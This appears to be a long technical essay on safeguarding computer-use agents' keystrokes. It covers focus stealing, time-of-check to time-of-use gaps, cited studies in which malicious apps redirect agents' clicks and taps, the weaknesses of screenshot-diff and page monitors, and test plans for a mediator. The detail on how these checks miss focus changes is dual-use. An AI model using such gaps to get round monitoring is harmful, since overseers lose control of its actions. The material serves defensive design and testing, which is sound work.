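Before computer-use agents existed, researchers studied the related problem of how a computer can tell that its user, and not a malicious program, wants an action. Roesner and colleagues designed special buttons that applications can include in their windows. When a user clicks a camera button, for example, the operating system lets that application take one picture. The button works only when it is completely visible and has stayed in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, which makes it harder to trick somebody into clicking it. A mediator that replaces shortcuts with clicks could also check that nothing covers the button and that it hasn't just moved.

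In this design, the operating system recognises a few fixed shortcuts. In the prototype, Ctrl+C, Ctrl+X and Ctrl+V give an application access to the clipboard. Applications can still use these keys for other purposes, as a terminal does when Ctrl+C stops a command. But Roesner and colleagues didn't let applications register their own shortcuts for granting permissions, because conflicts between them would become unmanageable. A mail program could therefore provide a protected Send button but could not make Ctrl+Enter equivalent to it.

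The system also treats only input from physical devices as the user's and stops applications from generating input for one another. An agent's simulated keystrokes would therefore grant nothing, which is right for a system meant to detect what a person wants. A mediator can likewise accept answers to its own prompts only from the user's physical keyboard or mouse.

*Gyrus* (Jang, Chung and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that checks what leaves the computer. The system's developers write a rule for each application, specifying an input event, the element that receives it and the text that should be sent. For a Facebook comment, the event is Enter and the focused element must be a text field named "Write a comment...". When a user presses Enter there, Gyrus records the text on the screen and lets a matching comment through. If an outgoing comment matches no record, Gyrus blocks it and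 alerts the user.

Gyrus uses the focused element's role and name to judge a keystroke. This works because someone has already found out what Enter does in that field. Its rules for Windows Live Mail and Gmail list only a click on the Send button. Gyrus would therefore block a message sent with a keyboard shortcut, because it would have no matching record. This would annoy the user, but no unapproved email would go out.

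Jang and colleagues considered reconstructing a message from keystrokes and mouse clicks alone, but rejected this because the system would have to reproduce the logic of windows, text boxes and each application's function keys. Reading the displayed text was easier, but their system, Gyrus, has to decrypt web traffic and needs a new rule whenever an application's layout changes. Its Gmail rule was written for a version of the compose window available only until July 2013.

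### The case for controls outside the keyboard

These difficulties support the more sceptical view that a mediator can't judge keys reliably and shouldn't be the main protection. Its developer can add more lookups, but each new application brings more exceptions. A confident wrong answer may also be more dangerous than no answer, because it makes the user less careful. On this view, developers should limit what the agent can do, so that a misjudged key can't cause serious harm.

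Isolation is one way to do this. Anthropic recommends running Claude in a virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, keeping sensitive data such as login details away from it, and limiting which internet domains it can reach. If the agent has no access to an email account, no keystroke it makes can send an email. If it deletes files inside the virtual machine, the user can restore an earlier copy. These protections apply to clicks, keys and undocumented shortcuts alike.

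A dedicated tool can let an agent do a task without using the keyboard. An email tool might let the agent save a draft but not send it, so a mistake about focus or shortcuts could not send the message. Even a tool that can send messages makes supervision easier, because the request specifies the action, the recipient and the text. Anthropic's desktop app uses a connector to the service if there is one, then the shell or the browser extension where they suit the task, and controls the screen only if none of these applies.

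The receiving service can also ask for confirmation. A mail provider could hold messages from an agent until the user approves them on a phone, much as some banks ask customers to approve a payment. The service already has the exact message, so it doesn't need to determine whether Ctrl+Enter or a button sent it.

These controls are stronger than key-by-key judgement for the actions they cover, but each has gaps. A virtual machine that keeps an agent out of the user's mailbox also stops it from saving a draft there, and once the user logs in, isolation no longer protects that account. Dedicated tools don't exist for every program, and Anthropic uses screen control where nothing else will work. A service can't require extra confirmation from an agent that it can't distinguish from the user, which is a problem when the agent works in the user's logged-in session. The service also can't detect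 an agent erasing an unsaved document on the user's computer.

Supporters of keyboard mediation also reply to the charge of unreliability that the mediator doesn't have to resolve every key, as long as it detects the ones it can't resolve and prompts the user about them. In the invented example, this took 11 prompts for 200 actions and missed nothing. Sceptics can answer that this result depended on there being no wrong resolutions, and that an attacker would try to cause one. Their objection is strong for untrusted pages and irreversible actions, where a limit outside the keyboard should be the main safeguard. It is weaker for a familiar desktop program whose menus the mediator can read.

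A tool that can only save drafts is the safest choice for the user who wants a draft. If the agent must work in Apple Mail, the mediator can resolve Shift+Command+D to "Send" and ask before allowing it. If the agent must work on the webmail page, the mediator should withhold Ctrl+Enter and tell the agent to use a visible control, then refuse the click if the agent chooses "Send".

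## Sending the keys to the element that was checked

An approved keystroke still has to reach the element that the mediator checked. Suppose the agent asks to type "Thanks, see you Monday" and a newline into "Message body". The mediator confirms that the field has focus, decides that the text and the newline are harmless there, and lets them through. Just before they arrive, a colleague calls, and the chat program opens a window with the focus in its reply box. The text goes into the chat instead, and the newline sends it.

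A keystroke reaches the wrong element whenever the focus moves, even if every button and field stays where it was, whereas a click at a fixed position does so only if something changes at that position.

### What can move the focus

Many changes of focus are routine. A mail program may open a dialog that asks the user to log in again. Some programs show notifications in a new window instead of a corner banner. Scripts on a web page can move focus between its elements, and often do so to put the cursor in the first field after the page loads. An agent that starts typing too early may put half a word in one field and half in another.

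If the agent and its user share a desktop, the user can move the focus with a click. The user's keystrokes can also mix with the agent's. On Windows, if the user is holding Ctrl when the agent's tool sends a "w", the browser may receive Ctrl+W and close the tab.

Focus stealing happens when a window, dialog or script takes the focus without whoever is typing asking for it. It may be deliberate or the result of careless design. A malicious program could wait until an agent was about to press Enter and then open a dialog in which Enter means "Allow". A similar problem can occur without malice. In *Mind the Gap*, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) give the example of a phone call that arrives just as an Android agent is about to send a message, so that the agent's tap answers the call.

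### What Windows and Wayland prevent

Operating systems place some limits on when a program can take the focus. Windows normally stops a background program from bringing its window to the front while the user is working in another one, and flashes the program's taskbar button instead. One exception is the program that received the most recent input, so an agent's click can allow that program to take the focus a moment later.

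On Wayland, the display system that has replaced X11 on many Linux desktops, a program called the compositor decides which window receives the keys. An application can request that the compositor activate a window, but the compositor may deny the request. Wayland also has no general way to send raw input to another program's window, according to the documentation for Cua Driver, a tool from the company Cua that lets agents control desktop programs.

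Android is more permissive. Qian and colleagues point out that any app can bring a different app to the front without special permission.

The Windows and Wayland limits mostly concern one program taking the focus from another. The active program can still open a dialog of its own, and a web page can still move the focus to a different field, so a mediator on either system has to allow for focus changes.

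### The observation-to-action gap

The risk grows with the observation-to-action gap, the time between the agent's last view of the interface and the arrival of its action. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured this gap for an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Qian and colleagues timed five Android agents on three tasks each and found average gaps of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds.

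The agent's model accounts for most of that time because it has to interpret the screen and choose an action. Faster models would shorten the gap, and ten tasks on one machine can't establish a typical value. But a dialog can appear in a few hundredths of a second, so the focus can easily move even in a one-second gap.

A mediator can avoid most of this delay by doing its own check of the focus after the agent has chosen its action. The check might then come only a fraction of a second before the keys arrive.

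That advantage disappears when the mediator asks the user for confirmation. The user may take half a minute to answer, and may open other windows to find out whether the message is ready to send. If the prompt appears on the same desktop, it will probably take the focus from the field that the mediator checked. After the user approves, the mediator therefore has to return the focus to the original element and check everything again before it sends the keys.

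### Three studies of misdirected actions

Qian and colleagues, Xu, and a third group that worked on browser agents all treat the gap as a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In security, this means that a program checks something and then acts on it after it has changed.

Xu assumed that a malicious program was running on the same desktop as the agent, with the user's ordinary privileges. In the trials labelled "window focus manipulation", the program brought a hidden window to the front one second after the agent's screenshot, covering a "Place Order" button the agent was about to click. When Claude was the agent, that window received the click in all 45 trials.

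Despite their label, these trials measured clicks and involved no keystrokes. A window can be in front of the others without having keyboard focus, so the results don't show where an agent's keys would have gone. They do suggest that keys might be easier to misdirect. GPT-4o's click activated the hidden window in only 57.8% of trials, and Qwen3.6-plus's never did, because both models tended to aim slightly lower on the screen and miss it. A keystroke has no position, so an attacker who had taken the keyboard focus wouldn't need to align a window with the agent's click.

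In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 10 open-source agents on 14 web tasks in which the page could change between the agent's observation and its action. The changes moved the layout, updated information such as a price, or made a code or session expire. All 10 agents failed on at least one of these kinds of change.

Three of the agents resisted the layout changes because they chose page elements instead of screen positions, so an action either reached the intended element or failed. They still acted on old prices and submitted expired codes, because the right element was there but the information around it had changed. A few tasks involved typing, such as entering a one-time password or filling a Google Sheets cell while other people edited the sheet, but none tested what happens when the focus moves.

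In the study by Qian and colleagues, a malicious Android app showed the agent an innocent screen and then brought a different app to the front before the agent acted. The malicious app had no sensitive permissions. Single taps from all six agents went to the wrong app every time. Android delivers a tap to whatever is at that point on the screen, and the agents couldn't specify which app should receive it. These examples are taps, but key actions that name no element have the same weakness.

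The agents didn't reliably recognise the switch afterwards. When it led to an unexpected confirmation dialog, they refused in 59 of 60 trials, but they accepted in 34 of 60 when the malicious app's earlier screen had suggested a reason for the dialog. Restricting an agent to certain apps made matters worse, because the agent returned to the malicious app more predictably after each mistake. The restriction evidently didn't block the misdirected tap, which a mediator could have done by checking the front app immediately before each input.

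### Why checks designed for clicks fit keys badly

Xu also tested a defence that compares the agent's screenshot with a fresh one just before the click. It cancels the click if any of three comparisons detects a change:

- the 160-by-160-pixel square around the intended click looks different
- more than 0.2% of the screen's pixels have changed in brightness by more than 20 on a scale of 0 to 255, leaving out that square
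- a new window has a title containing a word such as "alert" or "warning"

The defence stopped all 180 attacks that visibly changed the screen, raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials and added less than 0.1 seconds of delay. It stopped only one of 45 attacks that placed an invisible element in a web page, and Xu attributes that one success to an unrelated animation.

The first comparison needs a click position, which a keystroke doesn't have. A mediator could centre the square on the focused element instead, but it would first have to query which element has focus, and that query would already reveal whether the focus had moved.

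The whole-screen comparison can miss a change of focus because so few pixels change. A 1920 by 1080 screen has 2,073,600 pixels, so the threshold is about 4,147. Suppose the focus moves from an email's recipient field to its subject field. Each field is 300 by 40 pixels, and the browser draws a 2-pixel outline around the focused one.

- Each outline contains (304 × 44) − (300 × 40) = 1,376 pixels.
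- One outline disappears and the other appears, which changes 2 × 1,376 = 2,752 pixels.
- That is about 0.13% of the screen, below the 0.2% threshold.

The comparison would therefore let the key through, even if every pixel in both outlines changed enough to count. A blinking text cursor would add only a few dozen pixels. A larger field could change the result, since a 2-pixel outline around an 800-by-400 message field contains 4,816 pixels. But many editors draw no outline around the message and show only the cursor.

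A lower threshold of 0.1% would detect the move between the two small fields. It might work on Xu's quiet test desktop, where ordinary activity changed less than 0.04% of the pixels, but it would probably block many legitimate keys on a page with a moving advertisement. The comparison is better suited to detecting new windows, such as the one in Xu's click trials, which measured 210 by 80 pixels, about 0.8% of the screen. Checking window titles adds little for keys, because the focus can move to a window that was already open.

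Jiang and colleagues propose a monitor that runs in the web page while the agent decides what to do. It records when the page adds or removes elements, changes text, or changes certain attributes, such as those that disable an element or give its accessible label. It also records changes in the size of visible elements. If it has recorded anything by the time the agent acts, it cancels the action and alerts the user. When the researchers added it to one agent that had failed all 14 tasks, the monitor blocked every failure. A warning in the agent's prompt made no difference.

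The monitor doesn't watch for changes of focus, and a change of focus may not cause any of the changes it does watch for. Most of the monitoring relies on `MutationObserver`, a browser feature that reports changes to a page's elements, attributes and text but has no option for focus. The outline drawn around a focused element doesn't change the element's size either. Some pages alter an attribute when the focus moves, and the monitor would probably detect that. It would record nothing if the focus moved from the page to a chat window.

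The monitor can also be too sensitive for typing. Some message editors are built from ordinary page elements, so the agent's first letter changes the page's text. A mediator that checked the monitor before every letter would stop after the first one unless it ignored changes caused by the agent's own typing.

The table compares these checks with a fresh reading of the focus.

| What happens before the key arrives | Xu's whole-screen comparison | Jiang and colleagues' monitor | Reading the focus again |
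|---|---|---|---|
| A chat window opens and takes the focus | probably detects it | doesn't detect it | detects it |
| The focus moves between two small fields | probably doesn't detect it | detects it only if the page also changes something on the list | detects it |
| A price changes on the page and the focus stays put | may detect it if enough pixels change | detects it | doesn't detect it |

Reading the focus best fits the problem with keys, but it can't replace the other checks. As the last row shows, Enter might still submit an order from the right field after the price has gone up.

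### Reading the focus again just before sending

A mediator can repeat its focus queries just before sending a key and compare the results with those it used to approve the key. It should compare the window, the element and any open dialog, and also the selection if the key is Delete. If any of these has changed, the earlier approval no longer applies.

Names aren't enough for this comparison, because two open drafts would both have a field named "Message body". The mediator needs a reference to the particular element it checked, and must confirm that the reference is still valid.

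*Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for many actions and lets agents combine accessibility data, screenshots and code. When an agent acts on an element by reference, the tool first looks for that element in the live interface. If the element has disappeared or been replaced, or if the reference is ambiguous, the tool refuses the action and sends nothing, rather than substituting a similarly named element. If a mail program rebuilt its message field after saving the draft, the agent would have to look at the window again.

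Such refusals seem rare enough to tolerate. In 1,083 runs of desktop tasks with GPT-5.4, 88 of 10,783 calls to the accessibility and screen tools (about 0.8%) produced an error about out-of-date information. Some of these errors may have been the agent's own mistakes, such as using an old reference.

The protection is weaker for keys, because the agent can leave out the reference. The accessibility tool then sends the key to the focused window, and the screen tool sends it to whatever has focus. Wang and colleagues describe another check that compares the active window and the order of windows with the last screenshot, but this check applies only to input at a screen position. A mediator could require a reference for every key, or apply the active-window check to keys too.

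An age limit on the agent's information is a poor substitute for these checks. Cua Driver does not click on items found by its image-recognition extension if the screenshot is more than 60 seconds old. On Xu's 10 desktop tasks, no gap was longer than 13.23 seconds, so the focus could move while the screenshot was still within that limit.

Checking again can't completely close the gap between the check and the action. In Jiang and colleagues' implementation, about 0.13 seconds passed between the last check and the action. They tried to make a page change during that interval and succeeded in 2 of 1,000 attempts with one timing strategy and 3 of 1,000 with another. Browsers don't currently support conditional actions, but Jiang and colleagues suggest that a browser could accept an action together with a condition and carry out the action only if the condition still held. For the email, the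 request could be to press Enter only if this particular message field has focus.

A browser extension can come close to ensuring that keys sent to a web page reach only the element that was checked. It can register a script that receives each key event before the page's scripts do and cancels the event if its target isn't the element the mediator approved. This check happens during delivery, so the focus can't move between the two. The check doesn't help when the page never receives the event, either because the browser handles the key itself or because another program has taken the focus.

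### Stopping when the focus moves during typing

Focus can move while the mediator types a long string, so one check at the start isn't enough. The mediator can listen for focus events and stop when one arrives, or read the focus before each short piece of text. The first method is faster, but depends on the application reporting the change promptly. The second limits how much text can go to the wrong element. If each piece is five letters, for example, the mediator might misdirect up to five.

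If the mediator stops partway, it should report how much text it sent. Otherwise the agent may retype the whole message and leave "Thanks, seeThanks, see you Monday". The mediator should also release any key the agent was holding, because a Ctrl key left down could turn the next letters into shortcuts. This can happen with tools, including agent-desktop, that let an agent press and release a key with separate commands.

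Wang and colleagues' tool applies a similar rule to groups of up to 64 accessibility steps. The agent can include a step that waits for an expected change. For example, it can click a button, wait for a window named "Export" to open, and only then type a file name. The tool stops the group if an action fails, the wait times out or the tool loses track of the window. If it has tried to set the focus and can't determine whether the operating system will still carry out the request, it stops controlling the desktop altogether, because the delayed request might take effect in the middle of later typing.

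Some changes of focus are part of the task. For example, a login page may have six boxes for a six-digit code and move the focus to the next box after each digit. A mediator that stopped at every change would stop after the first digit. It could instead allow changes it had predicted, such as moves to the next box in the same form. Predicting them takes extra work, and a wrong prediction would let a digit go to the wrong element.

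These measures limit the damage but do not undo it. If a chat window takes the focus just before a newline, stopping after that newline is too late because the message has already been sent. The mediator should therefore check the focus again before every newline and tab, even if it treats the letters between them as a single piece.

### Setting a field's value directly

The mediator can often enter plain text without sending keys. Accessibility interfaces let a program set the value of many fields directly, and browser tools can do the same for elements in a page. The mediator specifies the element along with the text, so it doesn't matter which window or field has focus, even if the colleague's chat window opens halfway through.

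This method replaces whatever the field contained. An agent adding one sentence to a draft has to supply the whole draft, and anything the user typed since the agent last read it will be lost. The mediator should compare the current text with the text the agent read, and reject the edit if they differ.

Some pages run scripts when someone types, for instance to suggest recipients or enable a button. Setting a field's value directly may not trigger those scripts. A program may also appear to accept the new value without using it, so the mediator needs to check the result.

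Setting a field's value also can't replace many keystrokes, such as Ctrl+Enter or the arrow key that chooses a suggestion. If the mediator has resolved such a key to a command, it may be able to activate the matching button through the accessibility interface, which also works without focus. If it hasn't resolved the key, it still has to send the keystroke.

### Sending keys to a named window

Sending the remaining keys to a specified target makes them less dependent on focus. Each keyboard request in Cua Driver specifies either a window or the whole desktop. For a window, the driver normally sends the keys without bringing the window to the front or changing the active application. If the specified target is malformed or ambiguous, the driver fails before sending anything.

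Naming an application doesn't always give this protection. agent-desktop also lets an agent name an application, but it brings that application into focus and then presses the key, so another window could take the focus in between.

Cua Driver's methods depend on the operating system.

| System | How Cua Driver sends input in the background | A limit in Cua's documentation |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | events addressed to one program | some windows on another virtual desktop lose their accessibility tree |
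| Windows | messages to a particular window | the driver has to run in the user's own desktop session |
| Linux with X11 | events addressed to a particular window | some applications reject simulated background events |
| Linux with Wayland | depends on the compositor, with no general method | the driver refuses to send raw background keys |

On Wayland, the driver refuses the request even if it has the window's exact location, to avoid typing into the wrong application. The agent can then act through the accessibility interface or ask the driver to bring the window to the front. It can also send keys in the background to programs that run through XWayland, a layer for older X11 applications. This refusal is more useful to a mediator than an attempt that reports success but leaves the destination unknown.

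The documentation recommends a series of fallback steps when an action doesn't work:

1. Act on an element in the background through the accessibility interface.
2. Use a position in the window's screenshot. For keyboard input, the driver first clicks there to give the field focus.
3. For a web page, use browser tools that act on the page's elements without needing focus.
4. Bring the window to the front, send the input and then restore the previous application.

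A mediator should judge each step as a new request. The second step adds a click, which may activate something or, as ConnectOnion's developers found, leave the focus where it was. In the fourth step, the agent's own tool takes the focus from the user. If the user is typing a password, part of it may go into the agent's window. The mediator could wait for a pause in the user's typing or ask the user first.

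Keys sent to a program in the background may still not reach the right field. In *Inside macOS window internals*, Bonacci (2026) explains how Cua built the Mac version. Background clicks required undocumented parts of macOS, but keys were easier because an existing function can send them to a chosen program. According to Bonacci, macOS doesn't filter simulated keystrokes the way Chromium filters simulated clicks, and the keys go only into the chosen program's queue.

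Sending keys to a specific program protects other programs from stray keys, but the keys can still reach the wrong window or field within that program. Suppose Apple Mail has a draft open in one window and a list of messages in another. The agent sends Delete to Mail to remove a letter from the draft. If the list has focus within Mail, Delete removes the selected email instead. Sending the key to a specific window, as Windows and X11 allow, would prevent that mistake, but the key could still go to the draft's subject field instead of its body. The mediator therefore still has to check which element in the window has focus.

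Nor does delivery to the right field control what the key does. Ctrl+Enter on the webmail page would still send the email.

Bonacci reports that background delivery doesn't work with 3D programs and games, including Blender and those built with Unity, because they ignore input sent to a single program. Cua Driver has to bring them to the front briefly, so a focus change is still possible with these programs.

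### Giving the agent its own session

The agent can also work on a separate desktop, for example in a virtual machine, where the user's clicks can't move the focus and a call to the user's chat program won't open a window. Bonacci writes that Cua had long recommended virtual machines and containers, because an ordinary desktop has one cursor and one keyboard for one focused window. Cua had also built a prototype that let several people or agents work side by side. The prototype used containers to keep their input separate, so it could run Linux programs but couldn't control Mac ones.

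Cua Driver gives each connection its own session, but all sessions on one computer share the screen, keyboard and focus. The driver handles their input one action at a time. If two agents use the same desktop, one might click a field, the other might then click a different field, and the first agent's text would go into the second agent's field. The agents need separate desktops, or a lock that lets one finish clicking and typing before the other begins.

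If the agent works on a separate desktop, the user and the user's programs can't change the focus there. The mediator should still keep checking it, because the agent's own programs can open dialogs and web pages can move the focus between fields. A separate desktop is also less convenient when the user and the agent need to edit the same open document.

### An approved send in Apple Mail

How the mediator delivers the keys matters most after the user has approved something consequential. Suppose the agent presses Shift+Command+D in Apple Mail, and the mediator resolves the keys to "Send" and shows the user the message to Ana. While deciding, the user opens a half-finished note to a manager, then approves the message to Ana. If the mediator releases the keys, Mail may send the note to the manager instead, because that window is active.

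Sending the keys directly to Mail wouldn't prevent this, since both drafts are open in the same program. Choosing "Send" from the menu bar has the same weakness, because a Mac menu command normally applies to the active window. The Send button in a draft's toolbar, however, sends only that draft. The mediator can find the window it showed the user, confirm that the recipients and text haven't changed, and press that button through the accessibility interface. Mail then sends the message to Ana, whichever draft has the focus.

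## Testing the procedure and checking its effects

A mediator can misjudge a key even when it has found the right field, and it can send a correctly judged key to the wrong place. Its developer therefore needs to measure the rates of four errors separately.

| Error | What to count | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong destination | keys that reached a window or element other than the one the mediator checked | all keys the mediator delivered |
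| Wrong command | keys whose real command differs from the one the mediator resolved | all keys the mediator resolved |
| Missed consequence | consequential keys that the mediator allowed as harmless | all consequential keys the agent requested |
| Needless stop | harmless keys that the mediator refused or held for confirmation | all harmless keys the agent requested |

These errors can occur separately. If the user approves the message to Ana and the keys send the note to the manager, the destination is wrong but the command, "Send", is right. If the mediator identifies the bold shortcut as the italics shortcut, the command is wrong but nobody is harmed. A mediator that never resolves any keys has no wrong commands, so the developer should also report how many keys it left unresolved.

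A single accuracy figure would hide the worst error, which is missing a send. In the invented example of 200 key actions, only five sent a message, so a mediator that allowed everything would be right 97.5% of the time and miss every send. A mediator that asked about everything except text and navigation would miss no sends but would needlessly stop 15 of the 195 harmless actions, or 7.7%. One that asked about keys it had resolved as sends and all unresolved keys would also miss none, and would needlessly stop 6, or 3.1%.

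### Why task success and "OK" measure none of these

Benchmarks usually score a computer-use agent by the share of tasks it completes. If an agent types the first sentence of a draft into a chat window by mistake, then notices and writes the draft correctly, the run still passes because the agent produced the draft the user asked for.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, point out that a single success rate doesn't show whether an agent failed because of a wrong plan or a wrong click. They reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong, because the checker had rejected a valid result or the task was impossible. They sorted the genuine failures into nine causes, such as choosing the wrong control or repeating an action that changes nothing. None of the nine is specific to keys,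 and the review left out runs that passed, where a misdirected key can easily go unnoticed.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compares what agents did in office-style tasks with what the user had authorised, and reports that 12.8% of successful runs caused unauthorised side effects. The rate was roughly twice as high when a task depended on existing state or involved several tools. The benchmark tests agents that call tools, so it doesn't estimate keyboard errors, but it does show that a success rate can miss unauthorised side effects.

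A failed run can still do damage by changing files, records or settings. For this reason, *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark of work in older desktop software, sorts runs into four outcomes instead of pass and fail. For example, an agent that never finishes its draft may have archived a conversation while trying.

A tool's "OK" is even less informative, because it often means only that the tool sent the input. ConnectOnion's agent received three success messages while closing the editor it meant to use. An error message also doesn't show whether the mediator was right to refuse a key.

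### The nearest benchmarks

No published benchmark appears to score misdirected keys or unintended shortcuts, although several create the conditions that cause them.

The closest benchmark is probably OSWorld-Noisy, which *ENVS* (2026) introduces. It runs the OSWorld desktop tasks while scripts imitate a second person using the same computer. The 153 scripts do things like take notes in a text editor, open dialogs and push the agent's window aside. The benchmark keeps OSWorld's original checks, so it measures whether the agent completes its task. If the agent typed a sentence into the second person's notes and then completed its task, the score might not change.

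*RealGUINoise* (2026) tests seven agents with 42 kinds of interface noise and measures completion, safety and how far each agent strays from its usual path. Noise often changed the path even when the agent completed the task. The safety measure might catch a message sent by mistake, but the benchmark doesn't appear to report a separate rate for keyboard errors. *D-GARA* (2025) interrupts agents with problems such as permission requests and app-update prompts, and measures how often they still succeed.

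Xu also built a benchmark of 50 attack scenarios, including one in which the recipients change just before the agent clicks "Send". It measures whether the click lands inside the attacker's window, which has no equivalent for a key press. It also measures whether the attack changed the state of the system, and a developer could use that measure for key presses too. The recordings by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues include every key press, about 179 per task for the blind and low-vision participants. They show how people and agents use the keyboard but don't count misdirected key presses.

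A developer could adapt OSWorld-Noisy to log which window and element received each key. Until someone does, each developer has to test their own mediator.

### Cua Driver's effect reports

Cua Driver offers a better starting point than "OK". Cua's *Week of June 29, 2026* (2026) says that the driver stopped assuming success and now reports either that success was verified or that it was not. The current documentation lists five values for an action's effect.

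| Reported effect | Meaning | What a mediator should do next |
|---|---|---|
| confirmed | the driver read the change back through the accessibility interface | continue, but check a consequential result elsewhere |
| unverifiable | the driver sent the input but can't establish what it changed | look at the interface again |
| suspected no-op | the input probably changed nothing | look again before repeating the key |
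| partial | only part of the action took effect | find out how much before continuing |
| refused | the driver declined the action and returned a reason | correct the cause, for example by naming an exact window |

A result may also include a `verified` field. According to Cua's *All tools*, the field is true when the driver has read the effect back, false when the action ran without confirmation, and absent when the tool doesn't check. A mediator that treated an absent field as true would again be assuming that the action succeeded.

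The driver can rarely verify the effect of a key combination, because it can verify only actions that it performs on an element through the accessibility interface, such as inserting text into an editable field. In the Linux results in Cua's *Modality Test Suite & Harnesses*, key presses and combinations need a screenshot or another check of their effect. If the driver sent Ctrl+Enter to the webmail page, it would therefore probably return "unverifiable", whether or not the email had been sent.

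An unconfirmed result may come with a recommendation to try another delivery method. That is reasonable for a checkbox, but risky for a keypress that may already have worked. A second Ctrl+Enter could send another message or reach whatever took focus when the draft closed. The mediator should check what the first attempt did before allowing another.

### When Cua counts a test as passed

Cua's developers test each supported action on a real desktop, using small applications built for the purpose. When the driver reports success, the test passes only if something that the application or desktop itself controls has changed, such as the application's own record of the text it received. For background input, the focus, window order, real pointer and front application must also stay the same. A test can also pass if the driver refuses the action exactly as specified.

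A mediator's developer can borrow the rule with one adjustment. A documented refusal is correct for a driver that can't deliver a key safely, but a mediator's refusal of a harmless key still counts as a needless stop, because otherwise a mediator could pass every test by refusing everything.

Cua's tests check only whether key input is delivered, not whether an agent chose the right key or a mediator interpreted it correctly. *Modality Test Suite & Harnesses* describes an earlier suite whose main table of actions included only one key, Tab, and whose tests didn't check what it did. Cua's *Platform support* lists remaining gaps, including input method editors and multiple keyboard layouts for the Linux desktop Hyprland.

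A separate calculator test on Linux is an example of a useful keyboard test. The driver had been typing "8" instead of "\*" because it failed to hold Shift. On a remote display, keys could also be lost because the driver closed its connection before the server had delivered them, though clicks sent the same way got through. The developers fixed both faults, then typed "3\*4=" into a calculator and read 12 on its display. Without Shift, the driver would have typed "384=", and if the keys had been lost, the display wouldn't have changed.

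The testing program can also be at fault, so it has to establish which window has focus before it tests any actions. An early Windows test reported that seven of eight background actions had stolen focus. The test had never put another application firmly in front, so once the target window came forward, it counted every later action as stealing focus. After the developers corrected this, the count was zero out of eight.

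### Why reading a field back can mislead

After typing into a field, a mediator can read the field's value to see whether the text arrived. Cua warns that web pages and some desktop applications may return the new text without having applied it. In one case on a Mac, the driver set the value of a search field in System Settings. The text appeared, but the search never ran, and the tool still reported success. In another, a web view returned the new value although the page's scripts had received no input event.

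Reading "Message body" after Ctrl+Enter would be just as ambiguous. If the field is empty or missing, the page may have sent the email, discarded it or reloaded. If the text is still there, nothing may have happened, or the page may have been slow to close a message it had already sent. A "Message sent" notice is stronger evidence, but the page's own code produces that too.

The only direct evidence that an email arrived is in the recipient's account. In a test, the email goes to a second test account, and the test program signs in to that account separately to look for a message with a unique subject line. The program should also check the sender's account for changes that nobody requested, such as an archived conversation or a second draft. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends a separate pass over each run to look for side effects, because a checklist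 written in advance can't include every way a task might go wrong.

### A test plan for the email

The developer needs two versions of the mail program. One is a simple test page that records every key event with its target and lets the tester choose whether Enter or Ctrl+Enter sends the message. The other is the real webmail service, used with a test account, because only the real service shows what its shortcuts do. The plan below is for the test page, and the developer can repeat as much of it as possible on the real service.

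| What varies | Values |
|---|---|
| Focus | message body, subject field, list of messages |
| Selection | nothing selected, something selected |
| Enter setting | Enter starts a new line, Enter sends |
| Page language | English, German, Japanese with an input method editor |
| Interrupting dialog | none, before the mediator's check, between the check and delivery |

These values make 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 108 conditions. With five inputs in each (a letter, Enter, Ctrl+Enter, Delete and Ctrl+B), there are 540 trials. The program restores the accounts before every trial and runs the trials in random order, so that anything left over from one trial doesn't always affect the same condition.

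Each trial also needs a matching run without the mediator, to show what the key does in that condition and therefore whether it was harmless. The matching run also guards against a broken test. If the keys never arrive, no email is sent and the mediator appears to work perfectly. At one minute each, all 1,080 runs would take 18 hours.

The record for each trial has to include the intended target, the actual target, the resolved command and the outcome, along with the mediator's decision. The actual target should come from the test page and the other open windows. If it came from the mediator's own focus query, a wrong answer would appear in both columns and the two would agree. Some invented entries show how the records lead to the four rates:

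| Input | Intended target | Actual target | Resolved command | Decision | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | message body | login dialog | new line | allow | dialog submitted | wrong destination |
| Ctrl+B | message body | message body | italic | allow | bold text | wrong command |
| Ctrl+Enter | message body | message body | unresolved | allow | email received | missed consequence |
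| Ctrl+B | message body | none | unresolved | refuse | no change | needless stop |
| Ctrl+Enter | message body | none | send | hold | no email received | none |

A few cases outside the table need separate tests. According to Cua's *Troubleshoot*, Return, Space and Tab have no effect when the driver sends them to a field in a minimised Mac window. The mediator should detect this and prevent the agent from proceeding as if a form had been submitted.

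### Undo as a way to recover

Some mistakes can be undone for a short time. Gmail shows an "Undo" option beside "Message sent" for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, depending on the user's setting, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* gives the default as five seconds and says that undoing reopens the message as a draft.

The University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail* explains that Undo Send works by delaying the message. Gmail can't recall an email once the undo period has ended, and the option may fail if the connection is poor or be missing from desktop and mobile mail programs. Because of the delay, "Message sent" appears before the message has left. A test program that checks the receiving account immediately may find nothing, miss the send and record a success, so it should wait for the full undo period plus the normal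 delivery time.

Five seconds is shorter than the average gap between observation and action that Xu measured, so an agent that saw the notice in its next screenshot would often click "Undo" too late. The mediator could watch for the notice instead, and the user could choose the 30-second undo period. If an unapproved message starts to go out, the mediator should undo the send before asking the user, because the user may not answer in time.

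The test plan should include this recovery. After the mediator clicks "Undo", the draft should reappear and the receiving account should stay empty. Even if the undo succeeds, the test should still count as a missed consequence, because the mediator treated the key as harmless and allowed it. The developer can report separately how many of these mistakes the mediator reversed in time.

### How much a clean result supports

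Suppose a mediator handles 30 consequential keys and misses none. Its true miss rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Independent trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
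|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% |
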